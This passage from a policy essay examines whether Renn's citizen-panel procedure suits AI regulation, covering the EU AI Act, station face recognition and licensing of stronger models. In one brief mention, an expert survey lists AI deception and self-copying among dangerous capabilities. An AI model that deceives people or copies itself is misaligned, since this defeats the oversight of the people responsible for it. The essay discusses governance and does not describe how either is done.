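The procedure was fairer in how it treated participants than in who ended up taking part. Random selection in the energy study gave people without connections a chance to take part, and on the available figures it brought in more people with low incomes than participation procedures usually do. In RIFS's account of the Warsaw assembly, all 49 people who completed the survey said that the organisers had treated everyone equally and fairly, and 44 were satisfied or extremely satisfied with the outcome. However, the survey left out people who had already dropped out, and four-fifths of those invited to the energy panels never came.

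Fairness, as Renn and Webler understand it, also requires an equal say in how the discussion runs. The citizens in Germany had little say in this. Those in New Jersey claimed it for themselves, but the larger crowd on the second weekend consisted of whoever chose to come, so the randomly selected residents lost the equal footing that the draw had given them. The preliminary meeting that Renn and colleagues now recommend might have given participants control of the agenda without that loss, but none of the cases described here tested it.

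The record on competence is more favourable, with one large gap. In the energy study, New Jersey and Warsaw, citizens heard from experts who disagreed, or saw where they disagreed, and the New Jersey residents added local concerns that the experts had missed. The rejection of the sludge experiment was not a failure by this standard. The residents appreciated the material from the Group Delphi and supported this kind of research in general. They did not want it next door, with a new landfill planned and an agency they distrusted in charge, and no estimate of the risk from lead could have shown that they were wrong. The organisers largely did not examine whether panels handle technical estimates well when the answer depends on them.

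## Does the procedure suit decisions about AI?

Renn's later work offers a way to judge when a decision about risk needs public involvement. The IRGC framework, which his team developed in 2005, divides the handling of a risk into four phases. Regulators, experts and organised groups first agree on what the problem is (pre-assessment). They then collect the facts and people's concerns (appraisal), judge whether the risk is acceptable (characterisation and evaluation), and choose measures to reduce it (management). Communication with everyone concerned continues throughout.

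Who should take part depends on what makes the risk hard to judge. Renn distinguishes three difficulties, which the station cameras can illustrate:

| Difficulty | Meaning | In the station example | Who should discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Many factors link cause and effect, but research can untangle them | How lighting and crowds affect false matches | Experts from different fields |
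| Uncertainty | The best research leaves the size or likelihood of the harm open | Whether the cameras will keep people away from demonstrations | Experts, officials and the groups directly affected |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about what the evidence means or which values should decide | How much privacy to give up to catch a suspect | The wider public as well |

An agency can by itself handle a risk that has none of these difficulties. Under uncertainty, the affected groups discuss how much extra safety the possible victims want and how much the people who benefit will pay for it. Only ambiguity calls for involving the wider public. Sometimes people disagree about what a finding means, for instance whether the increase in brain cell activity caused by electromagnetic radiation is harmful. In other cases they disagree about values and priorities, which is *normative ambiguity*. Renn gives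 passive smoking as an example of high ambiguity with little complexity or uncertainty, so a risk may need a broad debate even when the science is largely settled.

Most risks combine the three, and somebody has to classify them before the public takes part. Under this rule, regulators who regard AI as a technical problem with some uncertainty would consult only experts and industry, so they could follow the IRGC framework without convening a citizen panel. The framework also lets stakeholder groups negotiate over margins of safety, whereas the three-step procedure of the 1993 model keeps them away from such trade-offs.

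### Two arguments for deliberation about AI

In *AI's Risky Business* (2021), Ryan Budish, formerly of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, applied this thinking to AI. He examined 35 prominent sets of AI principles and a few newer ones. Nearly a third made risk central, but none adequately explained how to measure a risk under uncertainty. Budish expected regulators and companies to drift towards numerical scores unless they deliberately chose otherwise, since programmers need precise instructions and companies manage by measurable targets. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has described 21 mutually exclusive mathematical definitions of fairness, and a developer who picks one makes a political choice, even if it looks technical.

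In 1997 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle because the EU had not separated the scientific assessment of the risk from the political decision. The EU lost again on appeal, but for different reasons. The appeal body held that a risk assessment may include factors that laboratory methods cannot quantify, because the risk that matters is the one people face in real life.

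Budish wanted AI regulators to follow the second ruling by hearing a wide range of stakeholders, considering qualitative evidence as well as numbers, and repeating the process as the technology changes. He suggested the IRGC framework as an imperfect starting point. He conceded that deliberation is slow, that countries will reach different answers, that governments can use vague standards to protect their own industries, and that a company may not know beforehand whether its product will count as high-risk. To show that technology companies can work with imprecise standards, he cited the Global Network Initiative, through which Google, Microsoft and others accept audits against human rights principles. But his evidence that this works comes from the initiative's own publication.

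Budish's argument supports only part of Renn's procedure. He rejects the idea that experts can measure a risk without making political judgements, and the three-step procedure depends on a version of that idea. He wants to include stakeholders, without random selection. However, Renn's procedure doesn't require a choice between scores and discussion, since the citizens can overrule the total score.

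Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, use Renn's concept of normative ambiguity to criticise the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as many in hiring and policing. Most companies that supply high-risk systems check their own compliance, so they have to decide what counts as unfair treatment, which errors matter most and how much risk may remain. These are value choices, and the right answer varies with the setting. For example, doctors usually worry most about missing a disease, while criminal courts worry most about convicting an innocent person.

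Private standards bodies can make some of these choices for the companies, since the law presumes that a system built to an official standard complies. Orwat and colleagues object to this too, because standards bodies have little experience with fundamental rights and some groups can afford to take part in their work much more easily than others. Normally a parliament or a high court decides whether a restriction of rights is necessary and proportionate, and it has to consider the public interest, whereas a company weighs the restriction against its own profits. Orwat and colleagues conclude that such choices belong in democratic processes that involve the people affected, and point out that the Act gives the public no explicit right to be consulted.

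A parliament could meet this demand without any citizen panels. Orwat and colleagues also argue that some rights, above all human dignity, should not be traded against anything. This counts against Renn's procedure, because a weighted score lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on any other. In the station example, a panellist who put enough weight on security would get general use as the highest-scoring option, however badly it did on privacy. A panel that dealt with such rights would need lawyers to remove the unlawful options first. This would matter in practice for the station cameras, because the Act already prohibits some forms of remote face recognition under certain conditions.

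Most of the choices that concern Orwat and colleagues are still open. The EU amended its AI law in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. Those bodies published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the rest. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so someone else still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

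Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, whereas Orwat and colleagues fear that it protects people too little, and the delay resolves neither concern.

### What people have tried so far

No one is known to have run all three steps on a decision about AI, or to have proposed doing so. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, offers policymakers a different deliberative sequence, with one "space" for agreeing on procedures, another for contesting what the issues mean and a third for deciding. Fourie's main concern is that the AI Act has no mechanism for assessing the benefits of AI alongside its risks. Renn's first step could help, since a value tree can include both.

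The nearest thing to the second step is a large survey of experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The survey was an ordinary Delphi with three anonymous rounds, except that the experts also saw one another's reasons. If organisations carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The figure for dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, was 21.5 per cent. With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent:

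- dangerous capabilities;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
- concentration of power;
- inequality and unemployment;
- environmental harm.

These figures are averages of what the experts believed, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The definition of a catastrophe also includes a value judgement. It covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Taken literally, the first two thresholds equate one death with a loss of $100,000. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have been thinking of different kinds of harm. In Renn's procedure, the experts would have estimated deaths and losses separately and left the comparison to the citizens.

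The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues never met, as they would have in a Group Delphi. More importantly, they rated risks under two broad scenarios, one with a package of safeguards and one without, whereas a performance profile compares individual options, such as outside testing and a delay. A regulator can use the results to decide which dangers to study first, but they are little help in judging which option would work better.

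Organisers have also consulted the public about AI. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, and the AI company Anthropic invited about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them online. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The participants did not have to weigh expert estimates of what each rule would do. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, together with Meta and other companies, launched a public forum on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Such a forum includes discussion, which an online vote lacks. But the companies have a commercial interest in the answers, much as the German Post Corporation did when it paid for panels on its own networks.

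### A rule for face recognition

Renn and colleagues listed five conditions for using citizen panels. There should be several feasible options, everyone in the community should be exposed to the possible disadvantages in some way, and participants should have some experience of the problem. Participants should also think the problem is serious enough to give up several days for it, and the sponsor should be willing to consider their advice.

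The station cameras meet most of these. A panel would have three options to choose from and could add limits on how long the system stores faces. Travellers know what it is like to use a station and be filmed there, but this experience could mislead them. Orwat and colleagues argue that face recognition can intrude on people's rights far more than ordinary video surveillance, because it can identify people and build profiles of them. The panel would need to see this demonstrated, perhaps on the field trip.

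The cameras scan everyone, but these systems can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, so exposure to false alarms is unequal. Renn and colleagues say that panels are poorly suited to decisions that create major inequities between social groups, because the groups that lose out will not accept randomly chosen strangers as their negotiators. There is also a 36 per cent chance that a random panel of 25 will include no members of a group that makes up 4 per cent of the population. With four such panels, the chance that all of them miss the group falls below 2 per cent. Organisations that represent the group could also add false stops to the value tree as a concern, which the citizens could not delete.

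The last condition depends on timing. A transport authority can still take advice before it buys the cameras, but once it has signed a contract for general use, it is asking for approval. If the authority consults early and runs several panels, the decision is a good case for the full procedure, because the dispute is largely about values, the options are clear, and a few months' delay would do little harm.

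### Permission to train a much stronger model

Suppose instead that a regulator must decide whether a company may train a model much stronger than any it has built before. Renn and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions like this unsuitable for panels because, in their experience, participants tend to choose the "easy" solution of opposing anything new, especially when the benefits go elsewhere. The regulator could offer more options, such as training after outside tests, training with independent evaluators inside the company, or a delay. But rewording the question may not be enough. New Jersey officials asked residents only what conditions a sludge experiment should meet, and the residents rejected the experiment itself.

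The procedure would be harder for the experts than for the citizens. Orwat and colleagues note that private companies hold much of the knowledge about the causes and extent of AI risks, which makes it hard for anyone else to check their estimates. A Group Delphi on a new model would need the company's own staff, who know the most about it but also have the most to gain from a favourable rating. Outsiders could challenge them only if the company gave them access to its tests. Even with that access, nobody would have experience of a model that had not yet been built. The panel might then receive an honest performance profile with a range so wide that it could be used to justify any option.

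A serious accident or cyberattack involving AI could harm people in countries that had no part in the decision, while the profits would go mainly to the company and its investors. A panel drawn from one country cannot represent people in the others. Panels in several countries would give more people a voice, but this would not settle what to do if the panels disagreed, and no regulator has authority over all the countries.

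Accountability is another concern. Renn and colleagues admit that citizens who will not have to carry out a decision may recommend something infeasible, and that nobody can vote a panel out or hold it legally responsible. They therefore propose that panels only advise. This works for an energy policy that a later government can change. It is less reassuring when a mistake might be irreversible, since an official could approve the training and afterwards blame the citizens. Still, company directors do not answer to voters either, and a panel's published reasons would at least make it harder for the regulator to overrule the public without giving reasons of its own.

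The most obvious obstacle is the time the procedure takes. The New Jersey project, which concerned a single farm, took thirteen months, from August 1988 to September 1989. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The New Jersey project took four to seven times as long as that. The workshops and panels take only about a week, but the interviews, the choice of experts and the invitations take months. The two-month gap before the citizens check their report would alone use up most or all of the wait. A regulator that had prepared nothing before a company applied would almost certainly miss the deadline.

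The procedure would therefore work best if it were run before there is an application. The citizens could decide what evidence a company must produce, which risks call for a delay and how much potential benefit would justify a given danger. They would then be choosing among rules instead of answering a yes-or-no question. Experts and officials would use the 60 to 90 days to check whether a particular model met the citizens' conditions. Those conditions would become outdated quickly, but the regulator could keep the value tree and reconvene the panels, as Renn and colleagues suggest for long-term problems.

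The AI Act offers a similar opportunity. Renn and colleagues found that their model works best where the law leaves an agency considerable room for interpretation, and under the Act the European Commission may write its own specifications where official standards are missing or inadequate. In December 2026 the Commission had about a year before the first high-risk rules applied, slightly less than the New Jersey project took. It could get something useful without completing all three steps, since the value tree, the performance profiles and the citizens' recommendations can each serve a separate purpose, as Renn and colleagues point out. An agency short of time could begin with a value tree for hiring software, for example, and show the standards bodies which concerns their drafts had left out.
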